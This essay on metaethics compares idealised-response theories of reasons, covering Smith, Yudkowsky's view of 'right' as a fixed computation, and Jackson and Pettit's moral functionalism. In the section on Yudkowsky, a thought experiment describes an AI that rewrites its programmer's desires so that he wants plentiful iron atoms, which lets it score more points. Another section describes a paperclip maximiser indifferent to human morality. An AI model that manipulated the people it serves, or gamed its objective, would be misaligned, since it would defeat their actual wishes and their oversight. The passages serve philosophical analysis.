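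Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, argues that this problem affects any account that explains reasons by people's responses while denying that there are normative facts independent of those responses. Suppose that what we would want if fully informed gives us reasons. Lillehammer asks why what we would want when drunk does not. If full information gives our wants this status simply because of the kind of state it is, then there is after all a normative fact that doesn't depend on anyone's response. If it does so because we would favour full information on calm reflection, we need to know what is special about calm reflection. It doesn't help that fully informed people would favour being fully informed, because that preference would itself be an effect of the information, just as a reader's gladness at having read a novel can be an effect of the novel.

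Someone who believes in independent values seems to face a similar regress. If she says that preventing torture gives us a reason because it prevents cruelty, we can ask why preventing cruelty gives us one. Lillehammer replies that she can stop there and call it a basic normative fact, because she already accepts such facts. His opponent denies that there are any, so cannot consistently stop at the same point. Lillehammer concludes only that if there are reasons, the view that there are independent values explains them better.

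This argument is strong against a theorist who promises to explain what gives reasons their force, but weaker against one who wants only to say what "good for Lonnie" refers to. Brandt and Railton are both willing to revise the ordinary meaning of "good", and they could say that the word now refers to what an informed person would want, even if no further fact makes information special. They would still have to answer David Enoch's question of why we should idealise at all.

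### Smith's "fully rational" person

Smith's 1989 account does distinguish the two novels. He says that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by "principles of reason corresponding to moral principles". One candidate is a principle of limited altruism, according to which it is desirable, at least other things being equal, to relieve someone's pain if you can. Smith also holds that it is irrational to believe an act is desirable and have no desire to do it. So if the principle is valid, Clara is irrational when she knows she could relieve a stranger's hunger and doesn't want to, however much else she knows.

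The principle contains the word "desirable", and Smith requires the principle to be valid. To find out what Clara would want if she deliberated in this way, we first have to know whether the altruistic principle or some egoistic rival is valid, which is almost the moral question we started with. So Smith defines one normative term, "right", in terms of another, "reason", and the definition also seems to be inferentially circular.

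Lewis warned against this kind of move in his own paper, writing that it "won't help to juggle terms" by speaking of rational necessity and then counting the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality. Smith answers him in a 1989 paper, in a footnote to a discussion of Philippa Foot, who had compared moral people to the citizens who defended Leningrad because they loved it. Smith points out that those citizens could not sensibly have disapproved of a Berliner for loving Berlin. But we do disapprove of someone who cares nothing for justice, and we think he is making a mistake. Smith argues that this makes sense only if we think reason requires us to care.

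At most, this shows how we think about morality. Smith accepts that there may be no valid principles of the kind he needs, in which case moral judgements would, strictly speaking, all be false. He connects "right" with "reason" but doesn't explain either word in other terms.

The 1994 account looks more promising because much of what Smith means by coherence is structural. For instance, the strength of someone's desire to catch a train should match how much she wants to reach the destination and how confident she is that the train goes there. We can describe this match without saying whether the destination is worth reaching. But for the same reason, coherence doesn't determine what is worth wanting. Clara's desires may be as coherent after the novel as they were before. A man who wants nothing except other people's suffering has a more unified set of desires than someone who cares about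 her family, music and justice. If we say his desires are unified in the wrong way, we need a normative word to explain "wrong".

Smith saw that people's desires could be general, coherent and unified and still be very different, so he added that ideal people must converge. He needed every possible ideal reasoner to have the same desires, because actual people might agree only by chance. If everyone alive wanted only that there be as much pleasure as possible, they would agree, but they might have wanted something else. Smith therefore had to explain why all possible ideal reasoners would converge.

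### What Smith retracted in 2024

Smith's explanation in *The Moral Problem* was that moral argument would eventually lead ideal reasoners to agree, because their desires would follow their improving beliefs about what was desirable. He now calls this explanation a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's arguments carefully. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who thinks that we should produce the best results overall, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who derives morality from principles that people could agree to. Each has made his own views coherent and has found satisfactory grounds for rejecting the other's premises.

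To say who is an ideal reasoner, we have to know whose premises are credible. We can't define credible premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because we were consulting ideal reasoners to find that out. In 1994 Smith tried to disqualify people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never showed how to identify either fault without presupposing which desires ideal reasoners would share.

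Smith still aims to explain desirability by what an ideal person would desire, and he still thinks that morality gives everyone reasons that don't depend on what they happen to want. But he no longer claims that all competent speakers share the moral concepts he analysed, since ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he supposed. He now begins with the idea of an agent, a being that acts on desires and on beliefs about how to satisfy them. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, he says that some kinds of thing supply a standard for ranking their members. For example, we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without approving of parasites. In his view, an ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, and would do so in a wide range of other circumstances.

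Smith then compares two ways of filling in this description. On the first, which he calls Humean, the ideal agent has coherent desires, knows how to satisfy them and has self-control. This agent is fragile, because at twenty she may want things that ruin her chances of getting what she will want at fifty, and other people may get in her way. On the second, the ideal agent also wants everyone to have the abilities they need to satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them, with some exceptions for people who would themselves interfere. She lives among other ideal agents, who want the same. Smith argues that she does what she has reason to do more robustly than the Humean agent, and that this account is just as free of irreducibly normative facts. He postpones the argument that no third description is better still.

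On Smith's new account, all ideal agents share two desires, to help and not to interfere, and these give everyone moral reasons. Their other desires can differ. Smith says he was wrong in 1994 to demand convergence on those as well, because their variety lets people choose how to live. If the novel has destroyed Clara's desire to help, it has made her a less ideal agent. If she has only cut her giving from a tenth of her income to a hundredth, the answer is unclear, because Smith concedes that his argument leaves the weight of each reason very vague. He thinks more philosophy could reduce the vagueness, but social rules would probably have to settle the rest.

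Smith's two desires, to help and not to interfere, are easy to describe without normative words, but the standard by which he selects them still uses "reason": an ideal agent is one who robustly does what she has most reason to do. He replies that this begs no questions, because rival theories can share that idea and disagree about what people have reason to do. That seems a fair basis for comparing the theories, but it is less clear that his favoured description wins. My desire not to interfere with you makes me safer only if you have the same desire, so Smith has to surround the ideal agent with other ideal agents. A powerful man among ordinary people might reliably satisfy his desires by dominating them. Smith answers that such power is fragile, because the man could easily have been weaker. That gives the man grounds for hoping that other people want to help and not to interfere, but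 it doesn't yet explain why he must want these things himself.

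## "Should" as a fixed computation

Railton, Lewis and Smith each describe an improved person and ask what that person would want. Yudkowsky begins with what "should" does in the mind of someone making a plan. Suppose a child is strapped to a railway track and a train is coming. If we should save the child, and flipping a switch would stop the train, then we should flip the switch. If pulling a string would flip the switch, then we should pull the string. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky describes this as value flowing backwards from effects to their causes. He writes that it didn't occur to him to question this, even when he was trying to question everything else about morality.

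Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on the post, objected that "should" doesn't always pass back so easily. Suppose we can press the button only by shooting a man who will then fall on it. We can't first decide that we should save the child and then infer that we should shoot the man, because whether we should save the child depends on what that involves. Yudkowsky answered that wrongness also flows backwards, from the shooting, and that here it outweighs the rightness. Ord replied that goodness and badness can add up in this way, but "right" and "should" can't. He thought it more useful to look ahead along each course of action and choose the best. Ord's description of planning seems better, but Yudkowsky's main question remains. Whichever way we search, we have to treat some outcomes as worth reaching, and we can ask what makes them so.

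We press the button so that the child will live, but why should the child live? If the answer is that the child could become a great scientist, we can ask why we should want more scientists. We can also question a general rule that it is better for children to live than to die. If we stop asking too early, we have no defence against a mugger who says that we should give him our money because then he will have it, and he should have it. But if every "should" comes from another "should", it is hard to see where the first one came from.

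### A label in a machine

Yudkowsky's answer starts with a simple machine for saving a child. The machine works forwards from its possible actions and marks every situation it could reach. It also works backwards from situations in which the child is alive, and puts a second mark on every situation that leads to one. When a situation has both marks, the machine has found a series of actions that saves the child, and it carries it out.

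The backward mark passes from the switch to the string to the button, just as "should" does. The programmers could call it "should" or give it a nonsense name, and the machine would behave the same way. The mark means only that a situation leads to the child's survival. The machine doesn't look for a reason why the child should live, because the marking starts from the child's survival.

This shows that a label can behave like "should" without referring to anything normative, but it does not yet show that our own word works this way. Yudkowsky adds that people, unlike the machine, also reason about rightness as if it were a property they could observe. If taking a waterskin was a good idea on the last three hunts, they conclude that it is a good idea in general. This habit saves them from working it out again, but it can make rightness seem like an extra property of actions.

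Yudkowsky compares rightness to a feature of numbers. A woman might see at a glance what would be left over if she divided a group of objects by five, so that seventeen pebbles look the same to her, in this respect, as two. She would be wrong to think the pebbles contained something extra, like an electric charge, but she is right that seventeen leaves a remainder of two. A later statement of the theory uses six apples on a table. "Six" names the result of counting them, and there would still be six if everyone who counted them made a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks "right" names the result of applying a much longer procedure to a situation.

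### What the word stands for in a person

In the machine, the label stands for one short phrase. In a human being it stands for Yudkowsky's huge computation, which is in effect a very long question about survival, happiness and much else. Nobody could write this question down, both because it is too long and because people can't observe it in themselves, any more than they can list their own neurons. This is also why "Why is happiness good?" sounds odd. Happiness is one of the things the question asks about, so we are asking something more like why four equals four than why two and two make four. (Yudkowsky answers G. E. Moore's objection to defining "good" in the same way.)

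The computation also includes the arguments that would change the speaker's mind. Suppose a woman in ancient Athens approves of enslaving defeated enemies, but would turn against it if she heard certain arguments that nobody has yet made. Then slavery is wrong in her own sense of "wrong", even though she would deny it. Her present values only approximate the morality she would have if she had heard every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

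A commenter called Marcello doubted that it would be coherent even for one person. Which arguments someone comes to trust might depend on the order in which she heard them, her mood, or whether she had just had coffee. If one order led her to condemn eating meat and another led her to accept it, there would be no single result for "right" to refer to. A few such gaps would be a minor problem for the theory, because ordinary moral talk may have gaps too. But if most contested questions were like this, the theory would imply that most claims about them were neither true nor false. How common the problem would be is unknown, because nobody has heard all the arguments.

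### The pill that makes you want to kill

Yudkowsky argues that even if "right" stands for something in the speaker's head, a change in the speaker's head cannot change what is right. He distinguishes two kinds of function. A function is a rule that takes one or more inputs and gives an output. "Delicious" can be a two-place function, which needs both an eater and a food. For example, oysters are delicious for Anna but not for Ben. If we fix the eater in advance, we get a one-place function, such as "delicious by Anna's present taste", which needs only a food.

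Yudkowsky treats "right" as a one-place function whose only input is a situation. Its output depends on facts such as whether the child lived and whether anyone else died, not on the values of whoever is acting. Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. If "right" were a two-place function that also took the agent's values as input, killing would become right for you. On Yudkowsky's account, killing would still be wrong, and the pill would only have made you stop caring about what is right.

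Another commenter pointed out, however, that the one-place function is just the two-place function with the speaker already filled in. The function that "right" refers to still depends on what the speaker is like before taking the pill.

### Ord's summary and the two calculators

Ord summarised the theory as the claim that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed". Full information here includes the relevant facts and the best philosophical arguments. He extended the summary to judgements about other people. When Anna judges that Ben should apologise, she is judging that she would want him to apologise if she were fully informed. Ord noted that this reduces "should" to wanting while still allowing Anna to be mistaken and others to persuade her. He also noted that Anna could be correct that Ben should apologise while Carla was correct that he shouldn't, because each judgement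 depends on the person making it.

This would make Yudkowsky's theory a close relative of Railton's and Lewis's. Yudkowsky rejected the summary in a follow-up post, *Morality as Fixed Computation*, which begins with an AI told to do what its programmer wants. The programmer weakly wants something that is hard to get. The AI would score 20 points for supplying twenty units of it, but 60 for supplying thirty units of something the programmer strongly wants. So it makes the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and supplies that.

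The instruction is hard to repair. If we forbid the AI to change the programmer, it can't even talk to him, because conversation changes people. If we forbid only particular ways of changing him, it has a motive to look for others. Yudkowsky thinks the AI's goal differs from ours at a deeper level. We don't think a future is good whenever the people in it want what they have. If we did, we would ask someone to make us want something easy to get.

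He then imagines two calculators. When you press "2 + 3", the first is meant to work out the sum of two and three, and the second is meant to work out what it will itself display. Whatever the second displays is the correct answer to its question, even if it displays 7, so only the first can make mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks we resemble the first. When we wonder what we should do, we are asking what will save our friends, how we can all have more fun, and a thousand other things, rather than what we will decide. "I should X" therefore means that X answers this question, not that I would attempt X.

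These examples are convincing against the view that whatever I want is right, but less so against Ord's view, which is about what I would attempt if I were fully informed. A faulty calculator can display a different answer from the one it would display if it worked properly. And if "I" in Ord's summary means me as I am now, before any pill or change to my brain, then altering me later makes no difference to what I should do.

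Even so, the two accounts disagree about what makes an act right. On Ord's summary, pulling the child off the track is right because I would attempt it if I knew enough. On Yudkowsky's account, it is right because the child will live. His version is closer to how people think, since someone running towards the track is thinking about the child, not about her own informed wishes. The disagreement also affects how we should argue. A man who says his moral intuition is disgust at interracial marriage has described his own mind without giving anyone a moral reason. Yudkowsky would answer that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent.

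The contrast is less sharp for arguments that nobody has heard. Suppose a man who enjoys beef would give it up after a million years of reflection. What makes it true now that he shouldn't eat beef? Yudkowsky could say that the man already cares about suffering, and the arguments would only show him what this concern implies. But Yudkowsky also allows for arguments that would change what the man values for its own sake, and even what he counts as a moral argument. Whether the man should eat beef then seems to depend on how he would respond to those arguments. This is like asking what a calculator would display after rewiring itself in every way its present wiring allowed. The question has a fixed answer, and the calculator could display the wrong answer today, but the question is still about the calculator.

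### Fixing what a word refers to

Defenders of dispositional theories such as Lewis's have another way to deal with the pill. These theories seem to imply that if our dispositions had been different, different things would have been valuable. Defenders can block this implication by adding the word "actually", so that something is valuable if we, as we actually are, would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. "Valuable" then refers rigidly, which means it picks out the same things even when we describe situations in which people respond differently.

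Units of length work in the same way. Suppose people decide that "metre" will name the length of a particular metal bar. If the bar had been longer, a door that is two metres high would have been just as high as it is now, but people would have used "metre" for a greater length and so given the door's height a smaller number. The bar fixes what the word refers to, but the door's height doesn't depend on the bar. Similarly, our dispositions could fix what "valuable" refers to without letting us change what is valuable by changing ourselves.

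A rigid dispositional theory and Yudkowsky's theory both imply that killing would still be wrong after you took the pill. The dispositional theory has the advantage that it can be stated in a sentence. A stranger can use it to work out what a speaker means by "valuable" by finding out how the speaker would respond under the listed conditions. Yudkowsky's theory explains more naturally why particular acts are right, because it mentions children and happiness rather than our responses to them. But nobody can write out the full computation, so Yudkowsky has to specify it by pointing to the one in the speaker's brain. He then depends on the speaker's responses much as the dispositional theorist does.

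Yudkowsky's account therefore doesn't fit neatly into either the constitutive or the tracking reading of the general formula. He thinks that the child's survival makes the rescue right, but that "right" is a word for survival and happiness, rather than something else, because of our concerns.

Rigid reference may also solve less than it seems to. Lewis thought that it made the underlying worry harder to express without removing it. If we had been disposed to value petty sleaze, we would still have applied "value" to whatever we were disposed to value, as we do now, and we could have said truly that petty sleaze was a value. The same holds for a community whose members have taken the pill from birth. When they say "killing is right", they mean the result of their own computation, and what they say may be true. It is also true when we say that killing is wrong in their community. Rigid reference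 therefore doesn't show that these people are mistaken about killing.

### Whether "should" comes back

Yudkowsky's account seems to avoid circularity when it uses questions like "Did the child live?", which contain no normative word. But it also includes "Has justice been served?", and to meet his own standard he would have to replace "justice" with non-normative terms too. He shows how this might begin, using a case in which three people find a pie. A fair division gives each of them a third, even if one of them is a psychopath who insists on having it all. That replaces "fair" with a fraction. If one of them had baked the pie, or was starving, equal thirds might be unfair, so a full replacement would have to cover an enormous number of cases. Nobody has written one, so we can't check that it would contain no normative words. Yudkowsky's reason for optimism is that brains are physical,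 so whatever they compute has some description in non-normative terms.

Even if he is right about that, brains compute many things, and we need to know which of them the word "right" refers to. The economist Robin Hanson raised a version of this problem in the comments. If the arguments that count are the ones that would move us to act, morality is what we would want after thinking everything through. If they are the ones that would only lead us to agree that an act is "moral", we still need to know what we would be agreeing to.

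Suppose a father wants the last place at a good school for his daughter, although another child needs it more. If "right" covers everything that would guide him after full reflection, then his partiality towards her counts too, and perhaps he should get her the place. Another commenter worried about this, because his plans gave more weight to himself than his idea of morality did. Yudkowsky remarked that we need a separate word for the prosocial values that people expect each other to share. He thought it would be confusing to call only these values "morality", which suggests that he meant "right" to cover more. If we want the narrower meaning, we have to pick out the father's moral concerns without using the word "moral".

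One way to do this is to say that "right" names whatever computation leads the father's brain to label things "right". The word appears again in this description, but only as the father's label, and a psychologist could study how he applies it without deciding whether he was correct. Someone who had no such label could not learn what "right" means from the description, but the rest of us could use it to identify what our own word refers to.

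"Should" could also return through the choice of arguments. A pattern of rotating spirals might, for example, make anyone who watched it indifferent to children. The pattern would change my mind, but it isn't a moral argument, and I don't want it to affect what "right" means. The computation therefore can't include everything that would sway me. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky writes that what counts as an argument is built into the computation. The later statement of the theory adds that the computation uses the conditions we would endorse for telling valid arguments from those that merely change our minds.

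"Valid" sounds normative, but "what we would endorse as valid" is another protective embedding. Whether this is enough depends on whose endorsement we use. Using the person's present endorsement gives us a description. But suppose a man now thinks that nothing a woman says about ethics deserves a hearing. An extrapolation using his standards would ignore any ethical argument from a woman. If he also believed that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who gives it, his standards would conflict, and we could criticise him for that. If he had no such belief, and nothing else he accepted would lead him to revise his standards, the theory would imply that he had ignored nothing valid in his sense of the word.

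Using the standards he would endorse after improving them would raise the same question again, because he would improve them by hearing arguments, and we would need to know which arguments to let him hear.

The description is therefore free of "should" only if it begins with standards the person already has. Yudkowsky accepts this. He allows that arguments can change even what we count as an argument, but he thinks everything develops from a particular starting point, and he defends relying on it on the grounds that no reasoner can avoid doing so. So his definition isn't circular in its wording, but it lets us say that someone's starting point was mistaken as a whole only in our own sense of "mistaken".

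### Do people who disagree talk past each other?

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to Yudkowsky that if "right" refers to something in each speaker's own mind, two speakers may be talking about different things. Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob means that his norms rule out abortion, Sally may have no reason to deny it, because she is talking about her own norms. Both of them could be correct, yet they obviously seem to disagree.

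Yudkowsky's first reply is that Bob can be wrong about what his own computation implies. He may falsely believe that foetuses are aware of the outside world. He may also let his religious upbringing influence him even though he thinks it shouldn't count. This explains how Bob can make a moral mistake, but not how Sally can disagree with him. Two people can each be wrong about their own computations without disagreeing with each other, just as they can each be wrong about what is in their own diaries.

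His second reply is that Bob and Sally may be using the same computation, or computations so similar that they give the same answer about abortion. Humans share an evolutionary history and much of their psychology, and Yudkowsky thinks that many apparent conflicts of values might disappear if people knew more and thought longer. Without good evidence to the contrary, Bob and Sally should assume that they are asking the same question, in which case at least one of them is mistaken about the answer. If their computations do differ on this point, they were wrong to think that they meant the same thing by "right", and so wrong to think that they disagreed.

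People plausibly share enough for this reply to work in many cases. Nearly everybody objects to torturing children for fun, and someone who defends a particular war usually has different beliefs about its effects. But one reader imagined a harder case, in which two people are fully informed and rational, yet one still thinks that we should satisfy as many preferences as possible and the other thinks that we should act only on principles that everyone could will. Yudkowsky's theory implies that they have nothing left to disagree about. Even if they had debated for fifty years, we couldn't tell whether they had ever disagreed until we knew how their reflections would end, and that seems the wrong way to find out.

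Yudkowsky's account can still accommodate part of what we call moral disagreement. If two sisters disagree about whether to move their father into a nursing home, they can't both get their way, even if "should" means slightly different things to them. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a later discussion of the exchange with Chappell, makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's claim that minds with different goals don't disagree about anything. The commenter objects that they surely disagree about what goals to pursue. Philosophers often call this a disagreement in attitude. It explains why the sisters argue, but not why each thinks the other has said something false.

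Another suggestion in the thread would limit the problem. People's personal ideals may differ even when they are fully rational, but nobody has shown that this is likely for justice. If it isn't, we can talk about justice instead of Bob's justice and Sally's justice. A psychopath who rejects justice is uninterested in it, rather than interested in a rival kind. This fits our ordinary use of the word. However, the suggestion assumes that reflection would lead people to the same view of justice, which is also what Yudkowsky needs to show. Evolution has given people similar minds, but it has also given them reasons to compete, and similar minds can care most about different families and tribes.

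### A mind that wants only paperclips

The second objection concerns minds unlike ours. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximiser, an intelligent machine that wants only as many paperclips as possible. It might understand perfectly well what human beings call right. It could predict that we would save the child, and it might know more than we do about what we would think after a million years of reflection. But this knowledge would give it no motive to save the child unless the rescue led to more paperclips.

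Yudkowsky gives up the common feeling that a valid moral argument ought to persuade anyone who understands it. For any argument, someone could in principle build a mind that it didn't move. If we discarded every argument that failed to move the paperclip maximiser, we would have no moral arguments left, and the maximiser would keep making paperclips.

On Yudkowsky's theory, a mind can be indifferent to what is right without making any mistake. This is a greater loss than being unable to persuade every mind. Someone could also build a mind that no proof in arithmetic would convince, and we don't conclude that there are no facts about numbers. But a mind that thinks two and two make five will go wrong somewhere, and as one commenter noted, its bridges will fall down. The paperclip maximiser need not get anything wrong, since it can build sound bridges, predict correctly and get what it wants.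 Smith tried to avoid this result by arguing that reason requires us to care about what is right.

We could define the paperclip maximiser as irrational because it knows what is right and doesn't do it. The later statement of Yudkowsky's theory treats this kind of move as a word game, because the machine would behave the same way whatever we called it. That is a good reason for engineers not to rely on the definition, but it doesn't settle the philosophical question. People who call the machine irrational are claiming that its indifference is a mistake, and they can claim this without expecting the machine to change its behaviour.

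For most people, the theory preserves a connection between "right" and motivation. The word refers to concerns that a person already has, or would come to have by standards she already accepts, so what is right is much more likely to motivate her than a value that had nothing to do with her. The connection can still fail. Yudkowsky says that if you took the pill and killed people, something other than morality would be controlling your actions.

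Allan, the commenter who objected most directly to this view, accepted that a particular human computation, which he called Morality_8472, could give definite answers, but asked why we should choose it over Morality_11283. It doesn't help that we should choose Morality_8472 by its own standards. Yudkowsky replied that Allan had just used the word "should", and asked what he could mean by it if not some particular morality. Allan can't easily say. But if he has to mean the morality he already has, a creature with Morality_11283 can use its own word in the same way and get an equally definite answer. Yudkowsky is willing to say that only our answer is about what we should do. The other creature can agree that this is how we use "should" and still have no reason to act on our answer.

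## Defining moral words together from ordinary moral opinion

In Yudkowsky's theory, "right" stands for a computation that nobody can write down. Frank Jackson starts from the moral opinions that people already express, which are easier to examine. He defines moral words together, using a method that David Lewis developed in 1970 from the work of the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Suppose a detective says that a forger and a paymaster tampered with a will. She explains that the forger is the person the paymaster hired to write the false will, and the paymaster is the person who hired the forger. Each description depends on the other, but we can drop both names and say that one person wrote the false will and another hired that person to do it. If exactly one pair of people fits, the forger is the one who wrote the will and the paymaster is the one who did the hiring. We can look for them because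 we already understood "wrote" and "hired".

### Three kinds of commonplace

Jackson and Philip Pettit call their use of this method in ethics moral functionalism. In *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995), they held that someone who says "this is fair" expresses a belief and not merely a feeling. The method is meant to explain what such beliefs are about. On their view, moral words get their meanings from their places in folk morality, the network of moral opinions that ordinary people hold.

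In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) sort these opinions into three kinds. Input clauses lead from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral ideas with each other, as in "what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

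Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way people argue about moral theories. Critics of utilitarianism object that it would sometimes let us punish an innocent person, that it always demands the best act however great the sacrifice, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern input, internal role and output clauses respectively. Jackson and Pettit think the debate would be over if utilitarians could answer all three, and that this is because the clauses give moral words their meaning. But the way we test a claim need not reveal what its words mean. For example, doctors test for malaria by looking at symptoms and blood samples, but "malaria" doesn't mean a set of test results.

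### Replacing the moral words

A small example shows how the definition works. Take three commonplaces:

1. If someone should do an act, that act is right.
2. No act is both right and wrong.
3. If an act is wrong, the person should do something else instead.

Now replace being right, being wrong and being what someone should do with the variables R, W and S, which stand for properties of acts:

1. Every act that has S has R.
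2. No act has both R and W.
3. Whenever an act has W, some alternative to it has S.

We can then define "right" as follows:

An act is right if and only if exactly one trio of properties (R, W, S) fits all three lines, and the act has property R from that trio.

W and S give matching definitions of "wrong" and "should". At the start we would have explained each of the three words by the others, but the definitions now contain no moral words, so they aren't analytically circular. They also seem to avoid inferential circularity, because we can check whether a property fits by comparing it with the three lines, and whether people accept the commonplaces by asking them.

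The definition would also explain why moral differences depend on other differences. If two women return identical wallets in exactly the same circumstances and for the same reasons, one can't be acting rightly unless the other is too. This makes sense if "right" refers to a property that we can pick out in non-moral terms, because two acts that are alike in every non-moral respect will either both have that property or both lack it.

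G. E. Moore argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", nobody who understood the words could seriously ask whether a pleasant thing was good, but people do ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, most philosophers think that this argument refutes definitions of moral words in descriptive terms, though some reply that a correct definition need not be obvious. Jackson's version of the method makes that reply easier to believe. On his view, all we know from the meaning of "right" is that right acts have whatever property fits the role. We still have to discover which property that is, so someone who understands the word can wonder whether it is right to maximise happiness.

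### The permutation problem

The definition requires that exactly one trio fits. Suppose the only choice anyone ever faces is whether to return a lost wallet or keep it. All three lines are true if R and S are both the property of returning a wallet and W is the property of keeping one. They are also true if we swap the two properties. So two trios fit, and the commonplaces give us no basis for choosing between them.

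Dropping the word "exactly" doesn't solve this. Jackson and Pettit's 2023 formula requires only that some suitable properties exist. Applied to these three commonplaces, it would count both returning the wallet and keeping it as right, since each act has the R of some trio that fits. By the same reasoning, both acts would also be wrong, which contradicts the second commonplace.

Michael Smith called this the permutation problem in *The Moral Problem*. Colours provide a simpler case. Suppose we arrange red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple in a circle, and define each colour only as most like its two neighbours and least like the colour opposite. If we move every name one place round the circle, so that "red" names orange and "orange" names yellow, all these statements remain true, so they don't settle which colour each name refers to. Similarly, if the detective had told us only that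 the forger and the paymaster were cousins, we couldn't have worked out which was which.

### Anchoring the network

Jackson and Pettit can answer that folk morality contains much more than connections between moral words. We could stop colour names from being shifted round the colour circle by adding that ripe tomatoes are red. In the wallet world, we can likewise add the input clause that keeping a lost wallet is wrong.

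Every act of keeping now has W. Since no act has both R and W, only acts of returning can have R. By the third line, whenever an act has W, some alternative has S, so every act of returning must have S and, by the first line, R as well. If we count properties as the same when exactly the same acts have them, only one trio is left, so a single moral judgement is enough to rule out the reversal.

Real life also includes choices that the judgement about wallets doesn't settle, such as whether to tell a dying man the truth or a comforting lie. At least two trios therefore fit again, one that makes lying wrong and one that makes telling the truth wrong. In *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, Williamson (2001) makes the general point against Jackson that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some set of properties satisfies it, it may be weak enough for several sets to do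 so.

Adding more judgements can cause the opposite problem. Suppose we add that lying is wrong and that distressing a dying man is wrong. If the truth would distress him, then lying to him and telling him the truth both have W. By the third line both also have S, and by the first line both have R, but the second line rules out any act with both R and W. No trio fits, so according to the definition nothing is right or wrong, not even keeping wallets.

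Moral functionalists avoid this by looking for the properties that come close enough to fitting the commonplaces. We then need to know which commonplaces matter most. We can't just count them, because we wouldn't give up "torture is wrong" to save two opinions about queueing. We could give more weight to opinions that people hold more firmly, which a psychologist could measure, but people have held some terrible opinions very firmly.

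It might help to add the link to motivation, that people who believe they should do an act tend to do it. This clause supports the trio on which people should return wallets if the people in a town usually return them, but it supports the reverse if they are contented thieves. So it connects "should" with whatever people are inclined to do, and can pick out the trio we want only if they are already inclined to do roughly the right things.

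Using it also raises a technical difficulty. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, points out that Jackson's output clauses are mostly about moral judgements, not moral properties. Lewis's method works only for words that we could replace with another name for the same thing. Even if what we should do is whatever maximises happiness, a woman can believe that returning a wallet maximises happiness without believing that she should return it, so we can't exchange one description for the other inside a report of her beliefs. The protective embedding that helped with the definition of "cow" therefore prevents us from replacing "should" with a variable.

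Jackson and Pettit had dealt with a related problem in 1995. Mark van Roojen, who reviewed their article that year, explains that they distinguish two ways of having a moral belief. A woman might work out intellectually that returning the wallet has the property that fits the role, or she might be disposed to reason and choose accordingly, for instance by treating similar cases alike and preferring the fairer option. Motivation is part of the dispositional belief, but someone can have the intellectual belief without it. This distinction explains how the woman can agree that she should return the wallet and feel no inclination to do so, but it doesn't show that her dispositions are aimed at the right acts.

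We might try to exclude the thieves by saying that *reasonable* people who believe they should do an act tend to do it. Van Roojen asks whether words like "reasonable" and "rational" are among those we have to replace. If we leave "reasonable" in place, the definition contains an unexplained normative word. If we replace it with a fourth variable, we can interpret that variable as "inclined to keep wallets", and the new clause will fit the reversed trio as well as ours. The clause about motivation therefore does little to fix what the moral words mean, and we have to rely mostly on judgements about particular cases.

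### What would make folk morality mature?

If particular judgements anchor moral words, it matters whose judgements they are. Suppose that "wrong" got its meaning from what people in ancient Athens believed, including that owning slaves was permissible. An Athenian who said that slavery was wrong would then have misunderstood the word. Jackson avoids this by defining moral words through mature folk morality, which is the moral opinion that ordinary people will reach through debate and critical reflection, or would reach if they continued. That Athenian and her neighbours can then be talking about the same property even though her neighbours are mistaken about it.

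In a passage that Robinson quotes, Jackson writes that critical reflection is "by definition, what any theory should be subjected to". This brings "should" back into the description of the process. Jackson could reply that this is the "should" of inquiry, as when we say that a physicist should check her instruments, and that he promised only to define moral words. That is a fair reply to the charge that his definition of "right" is circular, but it leaves at least one use of "should" unexplained.

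Moral questions can also affect what counts as good inquiry. Suppose a town is debating whether parents may hit their children. They have to decide whether to let the children speak, and how much weight to give adults who say being hit did them no harm. Someone who thinks children's interests count as much as anyone's will probably answer differently from someone who thinks children owe their parents obedience.

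If we describe maturity without any such decisions, as simply wherever opinion ends up, a government could make hitting children right by spending a century teaching parents that it was their duty. Robinson calls this kind of outcome a "bogus" folk morality. He notes that Jackson describes both where folk morality will or would end up and how it should evolve, and that only the description using "should" excludes the bogus outcome.

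We could instead require people to remove factual errors and inconsistencies, which is more promising because we can recognise an inconsistency without taking sides. If the townspeople think that nobody may hit someone who can't hit back, but also that parents may hit small children, they have to change something. But they could restore consistency by giving up either opinion. Jackson and Pettit say that present folk morality may also contain attitudes that "we rightly realize need to be jettisoned". They need the word "rightly" because consistency alone doesn't determine which attitudes to give up.

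We could also use whatever kinds of criticism the townspeople already accept as good. We can describe these without endorsing them, as with Yudkowsky's standards for valid arguments. But if some people trust scripture and others trust only evidence about children's welfare, debate may lead them to different conclusions. Jackson hopes and believes that opinion would converge. If it didn't, he says, we should take his definitions to be about what is right for a particular moral community, whose members would all reach the same mature morality.

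In 2023 Jackson and Pettit still think there is some reason for optimism. They point out that people who write books about ethics must expect to convince somebody. But a writer can hope to convince some readers without thinking that everyone would eventually agree. Jackson and Pettit admit that there may turn out to be several mature moralities, and that some apparent disagreements would then be merely verbal.

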